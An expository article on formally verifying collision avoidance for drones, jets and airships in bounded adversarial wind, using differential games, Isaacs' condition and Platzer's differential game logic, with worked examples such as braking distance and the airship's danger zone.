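# Proving that an autonomous vehicle avoids collisions in adversarial wind: the differential-game approach

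## The problem and the terms needed to state it

An autonomous aircraft has to avoid obstacles in wind that nobody can predict in detail. The differential-game approach is a way to prove that it will, by treating the wind as an opponent in a game. At every moment, the vehicle chooses its thrust and the opponent chooses the gusts, up to a stated strength. The opponent wins if the vehicle hits something. If the vehicle has a strategy that never loses, no wind up to that strength can make it crash. The mathematics goes back to studies of missiles and aircraft in the early 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to passenger jets and airships in wind.

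A small drone inspects the face of a dam, hovering ten metres from the concrete while gusts push it toward the wall and away again. Its operator wants to know whether the drone can hit the wall. What she learns depends on whether she tests the drone, estimates the probability of a collision or obtains a proof.

Testing means flying the drone, or a simulation of it, in many winds and looking for a crash. The winds can be random, or a search algorithm can choose them. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe methods of the second kind, called falsification, in which the algorithm picks a sequence of disturbances, such as weather or sensor noise, checks how close the simulated vehicle came to an accident, and uses the result to pick a worse sequence. Falsification treats the vehicle as a black box, so it works even when the controller contains a neural network too large for formal analysis.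 A single crash shows that the controller can fail, but even a thousand runs without a crash don't prove that it is safe. The Stanford researchers list it as an open problem how confident anyone should be when the search finds nothing. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1970, that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and a University of Washington lecture on testing quotes him.

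Estimating the probability of a collision also requires a model of how likely each sequence of gusts is. Suppose the operator draws gusts from such a model for 10,000 independent simulated inspections and sees no collision. A standard statistical bound then puts the chance of a collision below about 3 in 10,000 per inspection, with 95% confidence. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes such estimates as important for certification. But the bound applies only to gusts distributed as in the model. If a dangerous kind of gust is far more common at the dam than in the model, the true risk is higher than the simulations indicate.

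A proof would establish a statement such as "if the wind never pushes the drone faster than 2 metres per second, the drone does not touch the wall." This covers every gust pattern within that limit, including those nobody has thought of, and it does not rely on probabilities or on a list of tested winds. It implies nothing about a gust of 3 metres per second.

### One equation of motion

Let x be the drone's distance from the wall in metres, and let x′ be the rate at which that distance changes. A very simple model of the drone is

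x′ = u + d

where u is the velocity that the rotors produce and d is the velocity that the wind adds, both in metres per second and both positive when they point away from the wall. The distance x is the *state*, the numbers that describe the vehicle at one moment (here only one number). The rotor velocity u is the *control input*, what the vehicle chooses at each moment. The wind velocity d is the *disturbance*, meaning any influence on the motion that the vehicle does not choose.

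Both inputs have limits. Suppose the rotors can contribute up to 3 metres per second in either direction, so that u lies between −3 and 3. The largest effect the control input can have is the vehicle's *control authority*. Suppose also that the wind adds at most 2 metres per second in either direction, so that d lies between −2 and 2. This second limit, the *disturbance bound*, is an assumption about the weather rather than a property of the vehicle.

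These few lines are already enough for a proof. Let the drone follow one rule: whenever it is 5 metres from the wall or closer, it flies away from the wall at full power. Within that zone u = 3, and d cannot fall below −2, so

x′ = 3 + d ≥ 3 − 2 = 1.

The distance grows by at least one metre per second, whatever the gusts do. A drone that starts outside the zone can never enter it, because the distance would have to shrink when the inequality forces it to grow. This short calculation covers infinitely many winds because it uses only the worst value that d can take, regardless of when each gust comes.

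Describing a realistic vehicle requires more numbers, so the equation takes the general form x′ = f(x, u, d), where x is now a list of quantities and f is determined by the physics. *Aircraft Control During Cruise Flight in Windshear Conditions* (Botkin, Turova and colleagues, 2017) uses a model of a regional jet at cruising height. The jet has no obstacle to hit, so safety means keeping its height, speed and attitude within limits, but the mathematics is the same as for avoiding collisions.

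| Term | Drone at the dam | Jet of Botkin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| State | distance from the wall | speed, climb angle, altitude, angle of attack, thrust setting |
| Control input | velocity from the rotors | rates of change of angle of attack and thrust setting |
| Limit on the control input | 3 m/s | 5° per second for the angle, 0.3 of full thrust per second |
| Disturbance | velocity the wind adds | horizontal and vertical wind |
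| Disturbance bound | 2 m/s | 4 m/s in each of the two directions |
| Safety condition | distance stays above zero | among others, altitude within 150 m of the 5,000 m cruising level and speed between 100 and 170 m/s |

Botkin and colleagues found a region of states from which the autopilot can keep the jet within its limits indefinitely in winds of up to 4 metres per second. Such a region is called a *safe set*. When they raised the bound above 5 metres per second, the safe set was empty, so the autopilot could not guarantee safety from any starting state. A guarantee of this kind can therefore depend on a difference of about one metre per second in the assumed maximum wind speed.

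The assumption can also limit how fast the wind changes, as well as how strong it is. In the first model, the wind can switch instantly from 4 metres per second in one direction to 4 in the opposite direction, which real air does not do. Botkin and colleagues therefore built a second model in which the wind moves gradually toward its new value, with a time constant of one second. This adds two variables to the state, because the model must now keep track of the current wind.

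### Wind as an imagined opponent

The phrase "for every disturbance within the bound" refers to whole histories of wind, and there are too many for a designer to check one by one. For the drone, one history is a steady wind of 2 metres per second toward the wall. Another is a gust that reverses every second, and a third is an hour of calm followed by a hard push just as the drone comes closest to the wall.

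A designer can imagine an opponent who watches the vehicle and always picks the most damaging gust that the bound permits. This opponent could do anything the real wind does within the bound, so a vehicle that is safe against the opponent is also safe against the wind. The opponent is a way to reason about every wind within the bound, and the argument doesn't assume that wind has intentions. Roboticists treat other disturbances the same way. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) mentions a two-legged walking robot whose designers treated the errors in their model as an adversary, and describes this as "a mathematical formulation of Murphy's law".

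The wind does not have to play optimally for the guarantee to hold. *Operator-Theoretic Methods for Differential Games* (2025) explains that a player who follows an optimal strategy in a two-player game of pure conflict does at least as well as the game's value, whatever the opponent does. Botkin and colleagues simulated their autopilot against two winds, starting both runs from the same point near the edge of the safe set. One was the worst wind they could compute. The other switched between plus and minus 4 metres per second on a fixed schedule, regardless of the aircraft's motion. The jet stayed within its limits for 30 simulated minutes in both runs.

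The result depends on how much the opponent is assumed to know. In the usual set-up, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) follows, the disturbance may react to the control input up to the present instant but cannot anticipate later inputs. This gives the opponent a small advantage, so the resulting notion of safety is conservative. The assumption also has a physical basis in Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015), where an airship's propeller acts before the turbulence of that moment is known, because turbulence changes too chaotically to predict. The effect of the advantage can be small, since the safe set grew only slightly when Botkin and colleagues recomputed it for an autopilot that knows the current wind.

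A more serious drawback is that a worst-case analysis can rule out flights that would nearly always go well, because real gusts are probably closer to random than adversarial.

### Where the games came from

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs joined the RAND Corporation in 1948. RAND worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force, including how a missile should chase an aircraft. In Isaacs's account, which MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* reproduces, his colleagues proposed one pursuit scheme after another, and for each they found a manoeuvre that would let the aircraft escape. He concluded that the question had no answer unless one also asked how the aircraft should best evade the missile.

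His first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, appeared in November 1951. In one of its games, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty parking lot. The car is faster than the pedestrian but cannot turn as sharply. Mathematicians call this the homicidal chauffeur problem, and a full solution took 17 years.

Isaacs also coined the term *differential game* in 1951, according to a review reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*. It means a continuous-time game in which both players' inputs enter a differential equation, as u and d do in the drone's equation. He devoted a separate memorandum, *Differential Games II* (1954), to the definition. He remembered colleagues calling the work "Too hard" and "Not rigorous". A journal rejected the 1951 work, and he left RAND when it would not fund a longer investigation. Before 1965 the theory existed only in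 internal RAND papers, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. Other researchers largely ignored it until Isaacs published his book that year, according to Bernhard's *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (2015).

In the preface to that book, Isaacs observed that any control problem becomes a game once one adds an opposing player. Steering a drone is a control problem, and if the added player chooses the gusts, the drone takes the part of the pedestrian and capture happens at the obstacle. The analogy is imperfect because the car and the pedestrian each steer their own body, while the rotors and the wind push on the same drone.

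After a series of widely reported accidents, Isaacs, then at the Hughes Aircraft Company, studied collision avoidance between two craft whose pilots both want to miss each other. The same principles applied as in games between opponents, but the two players cooperated. Others treated nature as the opponent. Botkin and colleagues cite earlier work that used differential games, among other methods, to guide aircraft through windshear (sudden changes in wind speed or direction).

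### What it means to verify a vehicle formally

To *formally verify* a system is to prove, by explicit rules of logic, that a mathematical model of the system has a certain property. The proof covers only the model. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with KeYmaera X, a program for writing such models and proving things about them. If someone proves there that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it fell, and then renames the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx, the proof still succeeds but doesn't make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for a ball, because it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

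A report that a vehicle is verified raises three separate questions: whether the model is right, whether the proof is right, and whether the real controller follows the strategy in the proof.

The drone's model has at least one important flaw. The equation x′ = u + d lets the drone reverse its velocity instantly, but a real drone has mass and needs time to brake, so one that approaches the wall at speed could coast well inside the 5-metre line. A better model would add velocity to the state. The disturbance bound is also part of the model, and logic alone cannot confirm it. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) distinguishes verification, which proves a property of the model under stated conditions, from validation, which checks by experiment that those conditions hold and, at the dam, includes measuring the wind.

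Even published proofs can be wrong. In his 2015 article, Platzer reported a circular step in the correctness proof of an earlier method for differential games, and the researchers responsible confirmed the mistake. Checking proofs by computer reduces this risk but does not remove it. Proofs in KeYmaera X depend on the correctness of under 2,000 lines of its code, and an error in the rest, such as the automatic proof search, cannot make it accept a false theorem. But the program passes questions of real-number arithmetic to Mathematica or Z3, and checking their answers independently is practical only for problems of medium complexity.

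The controller can also behave differently from its model, and this gap between proof and practice is wider for a vehicle than for ordinary software. The proof for the drone assumes that it reacts the instant it reaches the 5-metre line, but a real flight computer reads its sensors at intervals. If it does so ten times a second, a drone flying toward the wall at 3 metres per second with a 2 metre-per-second gust behind it can travel another half metre before it responds. It would still miss the wall, but it would enter a zone that the proof rules out. Platzer also points out that the proofs use exact real numbers, which processors cannot practically compute with.

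The verified model often cannot serve as the controller's program. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) notes that such models contain differential equations and choices deliberately left open, such as "brake or accelerate, if accelerating is safe". Engineers write or train the controller separately, so something has to check, while the vehicle is moving, that the controller's commands and the sensor readings still fit the model.

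## Collision-freedom as a winning strategy

Whether a drone has a winning strategy against the wind depends on what each player knows, who moves first and who decides when the game ends. Platzer sets these rules in *differential game logic*, a formal language for stating and proving who can win a game that involves motion. In this logic, the vehicle is Demon and the wind is Angel, but the names are arbitrary, so this section keeps "vehicle" and "wind". With y as the vehicle's input and z as the wind's, the equation for the drone at the dam becomes x′ = y + z, where y is between −3 and 3 metres per second and z is between −2 and 2.

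### Schedules, feedback and reactions

An *open-loop* control is a schedule that the designer fixes before take-off. It gives the thrust y(t) for every time t, whatever happens during the flight. For a drone facing a single wall, a schedule of full thrust away from the wall is enough to avoid a collision.

No schedule can guarantee that a drone starting midway between two walls 20 metres apart will avoid hitting them. If the drone follows the same schedule in a steady wind of 2 metres per second to the left and in an equally strong wind to the right, the two flights drift apart at 4 metres per second. After five seconds they would be 20 metres apart, so by then the drone has hit a wall in at least one of them.

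A *feedback* control depends on the current state. Suppose the drone pushes back toward the middle at 3 metres per second for each metre of offset, up to its limit of 3 metres per second. At an offset of two thirds of a metre, it pushes back at 2 metres per second, which matches the strongest gust. A drone that starts in the middle therefore never drifts more than two thirds of a metre away.

Autopilots normally use feedback, but it is an awkward basis for a definition because some feedback rules have no solution. Suppose a drone must fly toward a wall at 1 metre per second when it is 5 metres away or more, and away from the wall at the same speed when it is closer. In still air, no motion starting at exactly 5 metres satisfies this rule. The drone cannot move to either side, because on both sides the rule directs it back toward 5 metres, and it cannot stay there, because the rule requires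 it to move. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) avoids such cases by allowing only feedback that changes gradually with the state.

Platzer's definition instead makes each player's input a function of time, which may have jumps. For any starting state and any pair of such functions, the equation of motion has exactly one solution. To let the wind react, the definition gives it a *nonanticipative strategy*, a rule β that takes the vehicle's input function y and returns the wind's input function β(y). If two vehicle inputs agree up to time s, the wind inputs that β returns for them must also agree up to time s.

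"Blow against the vehicle's thrust at two thirds of its strength" satisfies this condition. "Blow toward the wall now if the vehicle is going to turn left in three seconds" does not, because it depends on what the vehicle will do later. The condition still lets the gust at time s depend on the thrust at time s, which is the opponent's small advantage described earlier. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, justify this advantage by noting that, among all possible gusts, one will happen to be the worst for the thrust the vehicle has just chosen.

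### When the order of moves matters

Suppose that a disturbance doesn't push on the vehicle but can reverse the effect of its controls. A simple model is

x′ = yz

where y and z are each either +1 or −1. If the wind sees y before it chooses z, it picks the opposite sign, and the product is always −1. A drone 10 metres from the wall hits it after ten seconds. If the vehicle sees z before it chooses y, it picks the same sign, the product is always +1, and the drone gets away. Whoever moves second decides the outcome.

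*Zero-sum stochastic differential games without the Isaacs condition* (2016) treats both players alike by tossing a coin to decide who moves second. With a fair coin, the drone's average speed in this example is zero. In *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition*, Li and Li (2015) let the players randomise their choices over short time steps, and the results for the two orders of play converge as the steps shrink. Both papers' results concern averages, but a proof that no wind can cause a crash has to hold on every flight.

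The difficulty disappears when the two inputs are added. In x′ = y + z, the vehicle's best choice is 3 and the wind's is −2, whatever the other does. Neither player gains from seeing the other's move, so the distance grows at 1 metre per second whichever one chooses first.

*Isaacs' condition* expresses this in general. For a vehicle with equation of motion x′ = f(x, y, z), it requires that

max over y of min over z of λ · f(x, y, z) = min over z of max over y of λ · f(x, y, z)

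for every state x and every direction λ. The left side is the fastest progress in direction λ that the vehicle can guarantee when it moves first, and the right side is the same quantity when the wind moves first. For y + z, with λ = 1, both sides equal 1. For yz they are −1 and +1. The condition always holds when f is a sum of one part that depends on the vehicle's input and another that depends on the wind's, as in Platzer's model of an airship in turbulence. Where it holds, the order of moves does not change the safety margin that the vehicle can guarantee over the whole game. Both players can then use ordinary feedback, according to *On a Structure of the Set of Differential Games Values* (2008).

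There is an exception when the vehicle has no margin. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In a simplified form, the vehicle and the wind can each contribute up to 1 metre per second in either direction, and the vehicle must be exactly at its starting point when time runs out. If the vehicle sees each gust, it can cancel it and succeed. If the wind can react to the vehicle's moves, it can blow at full strength in whichever direction the vehicle sets off, until time runs out. To finish where it started, the vehicle would have to push against that wind at full power from the first instant, but then it would have set off the other way. The vehicle can finish arbitrarily close to the point but cannot hit it exactly.

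This example contradicts a lemma in Platzer's *Differential Hybrid Games*. The lemma implies that a vehicle that can get arbitrarily close to such a goal can also meet it exactly. Platzer uses it for safety conditions that include their boundary, such as "at least 5 metres from the wall". His argument for strict conditions, such as "more than 5 metres", does not depend on it.

### The exact claim

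In Platzer's definition, the vehicle has a winning strategy from a given state if the following holds:

for every time limit T ≥ 0 and every nonanticipative wind strategy β, there is a vehicle control y such that, for every stopping time ζ between 0 and T, the vehicle is safe at time ζ.

One can read this as a sequence of moves.

1. The wind names a time limit T, which can be as long as it likes but must be finite.
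2. The wind commits to a strategy β.
3. The vehicle, knowing T and β, chooses its control y for the whole flight.
4. The wind looks at the resulting flight and picks the moment ζ at which to stop the clock.

The vehicle wins if it is safe at that moment.

The vehicle's control may depend on the wind's strategy β, although no real drone knows in advance how the wind will respond to it. The wind still chooses after the vehicle at each instant, because β is a rule for reacting, and one such rule is to answer every thrust with the worst possible gust. In x′ = yz, for example, if the wind always chooses the sign opposite to the vehicle's, the vehicle hits the wall even though it knows this rule in advance.

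The same order of commitments is standard among researchers who compute safe sets numerically. Hirsch and colleagues use it, and *Approximate Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for a Class of Two-Timescale Systems* (2025) does too, where the disturbance selects its strategy before the controller selects its input.

An operator would prefer a single rule that works against every wind, without knowing β. Platzer's results imply that one usually exists. If the vehicle can win with some margin over a given flight time, it also has a nonanticipative strategy that keeps a positive margin against every possible history of gusts. However, that strategy may depend on the current gust, which a real vehicle can only estimate.

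The guarantee covers flights of every length because the time limit T can be any finite number, whereas Hirsch and colleagues analyse games that end at a fixed time. But the definition allows a different control for each T. This makes no difference in simple cases. For example, the drone between the two walls can use the same feedback rule for a minute or a year.

### Why the wind may stop the clock

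Checking the vehicle only at the end of the flight is not enough, as Platzer shows with the example of a race car. The car starts 9 metres before the centre of a finish zone that extends 1 metre to either side. Its speed must always be between 1 and 2 metres per second. If the clock stops more than 4 but less than 8 seconds after the start, the car must be inside the zone. The opponent controls only the clock.

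If the opponent had to announce the stopping time in advance, the car would win. For a stop at 7 seconds, it could drive at a steady 1.3 metres per second and cover 9.1 metres, just past the centre of the zone. For a stop at 4.1 seconds, it could drive at full speed and cover 8.2 metres, just inside the zone.

Under the actual rules, the opponent names only a time limit, say 7 seconds, and can choose the stopping time after seeing how the car drives. This means the opponent can always win. If the car is not in the zone at 4.1 seconds, the opponent stops the clock then. If it is in the zone, the opponent waits until 7 seconds, by which time the car has travelled at least 2.9 metres and left the zone, which is only 2 metres long.

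For a drone near a wall, the right to stop at any moment means that a crash in mid-flight counts. The equation x′ = y + z doesn't make the wall solid, so in the model a drone can pass through it and come back before time T. If we checked only at time T, we would classify that flight as safe. Bansal and colleagues similarly distinguish states from which the disturbance can force the vehicle into danger at exactly the final time from states from which it can do so at some time up to then, and they recommend the second notion for safety analysis.

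### A formula read aloud

Differential game logic packs the whole claim into one line. For the drone at the dam it is

x > 0 → [x′ = y + z &ᵈ −3 ≤ y ≤ 3 & −2 ≤ z ≤ 2] x > 0

| Symbols | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| x > 0 | If the drone starts away from the wall, |
| → | then |
| [ … ] | the vehicle has a winning strategy in this game: |
| x′ = y + z | the distance changes at the rate y plus z, |
| &ᵈ −3 ≤ y ≤ 3 | where the vehicle keeps choosing y between −3 and 3, |
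| & −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 | and the wind, seeing y, keeps choosing z between −2 and 2 and decides when to stop; |
| x > 0 | the vehicle's goal is to be away from the wall at that moment. |

The raised d stands for "dual" and marks the vehicle's input. The inputs appear in the order the players move. The formula is true because the vehicle can set y = 3 throughout.

The brackets contain only the rules of the game, and the condition after them is the goal. Replacing the square brackets with angle brackets keeps the same rules but refers to the other player. So ⟨…⟩ x ≤ 0, with the same game inside, means that the wind has a strategy to make the drone reach the wall.

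### New obstacles and changes of wind

Turbulence changes all the time, but other events are sudden and rare. A drone rounds a corner and meets a new wall, or leaves the shelter of a hill and enters a different steady wind. Describing such jumps as very fast continuous motion would be clumsy. A *differential hybrid game* lets the two players make discrete choices between stretches of continuous play. Here is one for the drone, where v is a steady wind and x is the distance to whichever obstacle matters at the moment:

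x > 0 → [(x := ∗; v := ∗; ?(x ≥ 5 ∧ −½ ≤ v ≤ ½); x′ = v + y + z &ᵈ −3 ≤ y ≤ 3 & −2 ≤ z ≤ 2)∗] x > 0

The semicolons mean "and then". In x := ∗, the wind sets x to any number, which represents a new obstacle appearing at that distance. In v := ∗, it picks a new steady wind in the same way. The question mark introduces a test, and the wind loses immediately if its choices fail. Here the obstacle must be at least 5 metres away and (∧) the steady wind no stronger than half a metre per second. The vehicle then flies through turbulence for as long as the wind chooses. The star after the closing parenthesis lets the wind repeat the whole sequence any finite number of times.

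The vehicle wins this game too. If it flies away from the current obstacle at full power, the distance grows by at least 3 − 2 − ½ = ½ metre per second. Without the test, the vehicle would lose immediately, because the wind could place an obstacle on top of it. The designer uses the test to specify how late an obstacle can come into view. Platzer's airship formula has the same structure in two dimensions.

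The logic gives each operator a rule for finding the *winning region*, the set of states from which a player can win. These rules work backward from the goal. To win "α and then β", the vehicle must be able to make α end in a state from which it can win β. The vehicle's winning region for a repeated game is the largest set of safe states from which it can always play one more round and end back in the set. A designer can therefore analyse the turbulence around one obstacle separately and reuse the result for a whole course of obstacles. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026), which extends the logic to a third player, contrasts this exact, symbolic calculation with methods that approximate winning regions numerically.

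The players can also choose between games. In α ∪ β, the wind chooses whether to play α or β. A superscript d after a game swaps the players' roles, so in (α ∪ β)ᵈ the vehicle chooses. It might choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right.

When choices are discrete, it can matter who moves first, even if the players' inputs add. Platzer's course slides *Hybrid Systems & Games* include a cart that two players push. Each picks a push of +1 or −1, and the cart then rolls for as long as Angel chooses, with both pushes held constant. If the cart starts at rest and Demon wants it to be at rest when the game ends, he can choose second and cancel Angel's push, but if he has to choose first, Angel can push the same way and the cart speeds up. Isaacs' condition makes the order irrelevant only when both players can change their inputs at every instant. A flight computer that holds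 each command for a tenth of a second is partly in the position of the player who chooses first, because the wind can change before the next command.

### One side always has a winning strategy

Platzer (2015), in *Differential Game Logic*, proves that hybrid games are *determined*, which means that from each state exactly one player has a winning strategy. Many games lack this property, such as noughts and crosses, which ends in a draw with correct play. Hybrid games have no draws because every play ends after a finite time and a player who cannot make a legal move loses; otherwise the winner depends on whether the goal is met. *Differential Hybrid Games* extends the theorem to games with continuous turbulence.

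The proof for the continuous part is short. The vehicle wins if, for every T and every β, some y is safe at every ζ. If that is false, then for some T and β, every y is unsafe at some ζ, which is what it means for the wind to have a winning strategy.

The argument works because both statements let the wind see the current input and decide when the game stops. The theorem depends on this fixed order of moves, because if each player had to win without seeing the other's current move, neither could guarantee a win in the game x′ = yz.

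If a proof attempt fails, determinacy implies that either the vehicle can win and nobody has found the proof yet, or some pattern of gusts within the bound defeats every control. The theorem gives no general method for finding out which. The natural procedure works backward from the goal one round at a time, but Platzer shows that for some hybrid games it is still unfinished after infinitely many rounds.

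### A strategy that exists and a program that plays it

A proof that a winning strategy exists does not necessarily provide software that can fly the vehicle. The control y in the definition may depend on β, which the drone never has access to. It can also be almost any function of time, including one that switches faster than a motor can respond.

The proof may also contain no strategy. Because the game is determined, one can prove that the vehicle has a winning strategy by assuming that the wind has one and deriving a contradiction. Such a proof shows that a safe control exists in every case without describing any. In a footnote to *Differential Game Logic*, Platzer distinguishes the existence of a winning strategy from ways to exhibit it. He notes that once the winning states are known, the vehicle could search at each moment for an action that keeps it among them, but the search can be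 hard when there are infinitely many actions.

The drone at the dam has no such gap, since the proof consists of the instruction to fly away at full power. *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) uses a stricter version of the logic that rules out proofs by contradiction of this kind. In that version, every proof that a player wins contains a strategy that a computer can extract and carry out.

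## How strong the wind may be: a proof worked through for an airship

A vehicle can have a winning strategy that takes an impractical amount of room to carry out. The room it needs depends on how the disturbance bound compares with its control authority, and braking is the simplest example.

A vehicle approaches a wall at speed s. Full braking slows it by a metres per second every second, but an opponent can push it forward and cancel up to w of that deceleration, as a tailwind might. In the worst case the vehicle slows at the rate a − w. It then stops after s/(a − w) seconds, and its average speed on the way is half of s, so it needs a gap of

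s² / (2(a − w)).

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second with brakes of a = 3 needs a gap of 16.7 metres to stop when there is no disturbance. With w = 1 it needs 25 metres, with w = 2 it needs 50, and with w = 2.5 it needs 100. The gap grows faster and faster because it is inversely proportional to the *net authority* a − w, the control authority minus the disturbance bound. At w = 3 the net authority is zero, so no gap is large enough.

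Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System* (2009), prove a more general version for trains. A train receives permission to travel up to a certain point on the track, which it may not pass faster than a set speed d. If the train's speed is v and its braking power is b, it can respect the limit exactly when

v² − d² ≤ 2(b − u) × (distance to the point),

where u is the most that wind, friction and similar effects can subtract from the braking power. With d = 0 this is the gap above. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient: a train that violates it will pass the point too fast under the worst disturbance, even with the brakes fully on. So an engineer who finds 50 metres too long cannot shorten the distance with a cleverer controller. She needs stronger brakes, a lower speed or a good reason to assume a smaller disturbance.

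### The airship's game

The braking vehicle has only one sensible move. Steering around an obstacle is harder, and Platzer's main example of a differential hybrid game is an airship that has to do this in wind. Buoyancy keeps the airship up, so its propeller is free to push it sideways in any direction. At a fixed height its motion is

x′ = v + py + rz

where x is now a position on a map and all the other bold choices are arrows on that map too, except for the two numbers p and r:

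- v is the steady wind, which the airship knows.
- y is the airship's control input, an arrow of length at most 1. Its direction is that of the propeller and its length is the fraction of full power.
- p is the speed that the propeller gives at full power, the control authority.
- z is the opponent's input, also an arrow of length at most 1, and r is the greatest speed that turbulence can add, the disturbance bound.

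The opponent controls the turbulence but, for now, not the steady wind. The obstacle is a disc of radius c centred at the origin of the map. The airship is safe as long as |x| ≥ c, where |x|, the length of the arrow x, is the airship's distance from the centre. The model treats the airship as a point, so c has to include the airship's size.

Platzer distinguishes three cases. If p is greater than |v| + r, the propeller can overpower the steady wind and the turbulence together. If r is greater than p, he considers the airship lost. If p is between r and |v| + r, the propeller is stronger than the turbulence but cannot also hold the airship against the steady wind, so the airship has to start its manoeuvre early enough.

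### A rule for conditions that stay true

Platzer's rule for *differential game invariants* replaces whole histories of gusts with a check at each state. A differential game invariant is a condition that the vehicle can always keep true. For a condition of the form e ≥ 0, where e is an expression in the state, the rule is:

> Suppose that in every state x, the vehicle can choose an allowed y that keeps e from decreasing under x′ = f(x, y, z) for every allowed z the opponent might choose. Then a vehicle that starts with e ≥ 0 has a strategy to keep e ≥ 0 for as long as the opponent lets the game run.

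The order of "there is a y" and "for every z" matches the order of moves in the game, in which the opponent sees the vehicle's input before choosing. The check concerns only real numbers, not functions of time, and an algorithm can always decide it when the expressions are polynomial. The difficult part for the person doing the proof is finding a suitable e.

One of Platzer's small examples is the game x′ = −1 + 2y + z, with y and z between −1 and 1, and the condition x³ ≥ 1. A steady drift of 1 pushes x down, the vehicle can push up with 2, and the opponent can push down with 1. The rate of change of x³ is 3x² times x′. If the vehicle chooses y = 1, then x′ = 1 + z, which is never negative, so x³ never falls. The vehicle has no authority to spare, since its net authority over the opponent, 2 − 1 = 1, exactly matches the drift.

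The same check works for the braking vehicle. Let g be the gap to the wall and let e = 2(a − w)g − s², which is at least zero when the gap is long enough. Under full braking the gap changes at the rate −s and the speed at the rate −a + z, where z is at most w. The rate of change of e is then

−2(a − w)s + 2s(a − z) = 2s(w − z),

which is at least zero while the vehicle moves forward. If the disturbance is weaker than its bound, e grows and the vehicle stops with room to spare.

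Platzer needed the Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation for the value of a game, to prove that a good choice at every state results in a good flight.

### A propeller that overpowers the wind

Suppose first that the net authority p − r is at least |v|. Then the airship can steer directly away from the obstacle, whatever the wind does.

To apply the rule, take e = |x|² − c². The rate of change of |x|² is 2x · x′, where the dot stands for the scalar product: for two arrows, the length of one times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. Let the airship choose y = x/|x|, the arrow of length 1 that points directly away from the centre. Then

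2x · (v + py + rz) ≥ 2|x| (−|v| + p − r) ≥ 0.

The first step assumes the worst case, in which the steady wind and the turbulence both blow directly toward the obstacle. The second step assumes that p − r is at least |v|. (At the centre, where x = 0, the rate is zero for any y.) The distance to the obstacle therefore never has to shrink, so every position outside the obstacle is safe, including one that touches its edge.

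With p = 0.75 and r = 0.5, this proof works only in steady winds of up to 0.25, a third of the propeller's speed.

### A steady wind too strong to resist

Now suppose the turbulence is weaker than the propeller but the steady wind exceeds the net authority, so that 0 < p − r < |v|. The opponent can answer any thrust y with z = −y, which cancels part of the thrust and leaves the velocity v + (p − r)y. Since p − r is smaller than |v|, the airship drifts downwind whatever it does. It can't hover in front of an obstacle, so it has to pass on one side.

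The proof replaces the round obstacle with a straight line that touches the disc. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to the line and pointing away from the disc. A position x is on or beyond the line when n · x ≥ c. An airship that stays beyond the line cannot hit the disc, because |x| ≥ n · x > c.

Let the airship steer in the direction n at full power, so that y = n. Then n · x changes at the rate

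n · v + p + r (n · z) ≥ n · v + p − r,

since the turbulence can at worst blow in the direction −n. The airship can therefore stay beyond the line forever if n · v is at least −(p − r). In words, the steady wind may push the airship back toward the line, but no faster than the net authority.

The tangents that matter most are the two for which n · v = −(p − r). There the steady wind and the net authority cancel exactly. One of the two lines passes the obstacle on the left and the other on the right, and they meet upwind of it at the point

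q = −cv/(p − r).

The point q lies on both lines, since n · q = −c(n · v)/(p − r) = c. Platzer reaches the same point by a rough estimate. Against the worst turbulence, the airship may need time c/(p − r) to move sideways by one obstacle radius, and in that time the steady wind carries it a distance c|v|/(p − r).

His safety condition, which he calls C, is that the airship is beyond at least one of the two tangents. It excludes everything between them from q onward. He writes it as

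c q · (x − q) ± √(|q|² − c²) q⊥ · x ≥ 0,

where q⊥ is q turned by a right angle and the condition must hold for at least one of the two signs. Dividing by |q|² turns this into n · x ≥ c, with one n for each sign.

Platzer's rule for "or" requires one input that improves both parts of the condition at once. No such input exists for "beyond the left tangent or beyond the right tangent", because the two tangents require steering in different directions. He therefore splits the proof by the side on which the airship starts and applies the rule separately in each case, just as the airship itself has to commit to a side.

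Once the airship has committed, it steers in the fixed direction n until the obstacle or the steady wind changes. It doesn't need to measure the gusts or to measure its position again. The fixed schedule, which failed for a drone between two walls, is enough for an airship avoiding a single obstacle.

### The danger zone in numbers

Platzer illustrates the game with p = 0.75 and r = 0.5, which gives a net authority of 0.25. If we add a steady wind of strength 1 and an obstacle of radius 1, the apex q lies 4 radii upwind of the obstacle's centre. Each tangent then makes an angle of about 14.5 degrees with the wind direction, since the sine of that angle is c/|q| = 0.25.

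In more familiar units, this could be an airship with a propeller speed of 7.5 m/s in a steady wind of 10 m/s, with turbulence of up to 5 m/s and an obstacle 50 metres in radius. The apex is then 200 metres from the obstacle's centre. An airship at the apex that steers along n points its propeller 14.5 degrees into the wind from straight across. Under the worst turbulence, it moves along the tangent and just touches the obstacle's edge after 20 seconds. If it steered straight across the wind instead, the worst turbulence could make it collide with the obstacle, on a course passing within 46 metres of the centre.

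Raising the turbulence bound by 40%, from 5 to 7 metres per second, reduces the net authority to 0.5 and moves the apex out to 1,000 metres, or 20 radii. The danger zone becomes five times as long. Braking shows the same effect, with a − w in the denominator instead of p − r.

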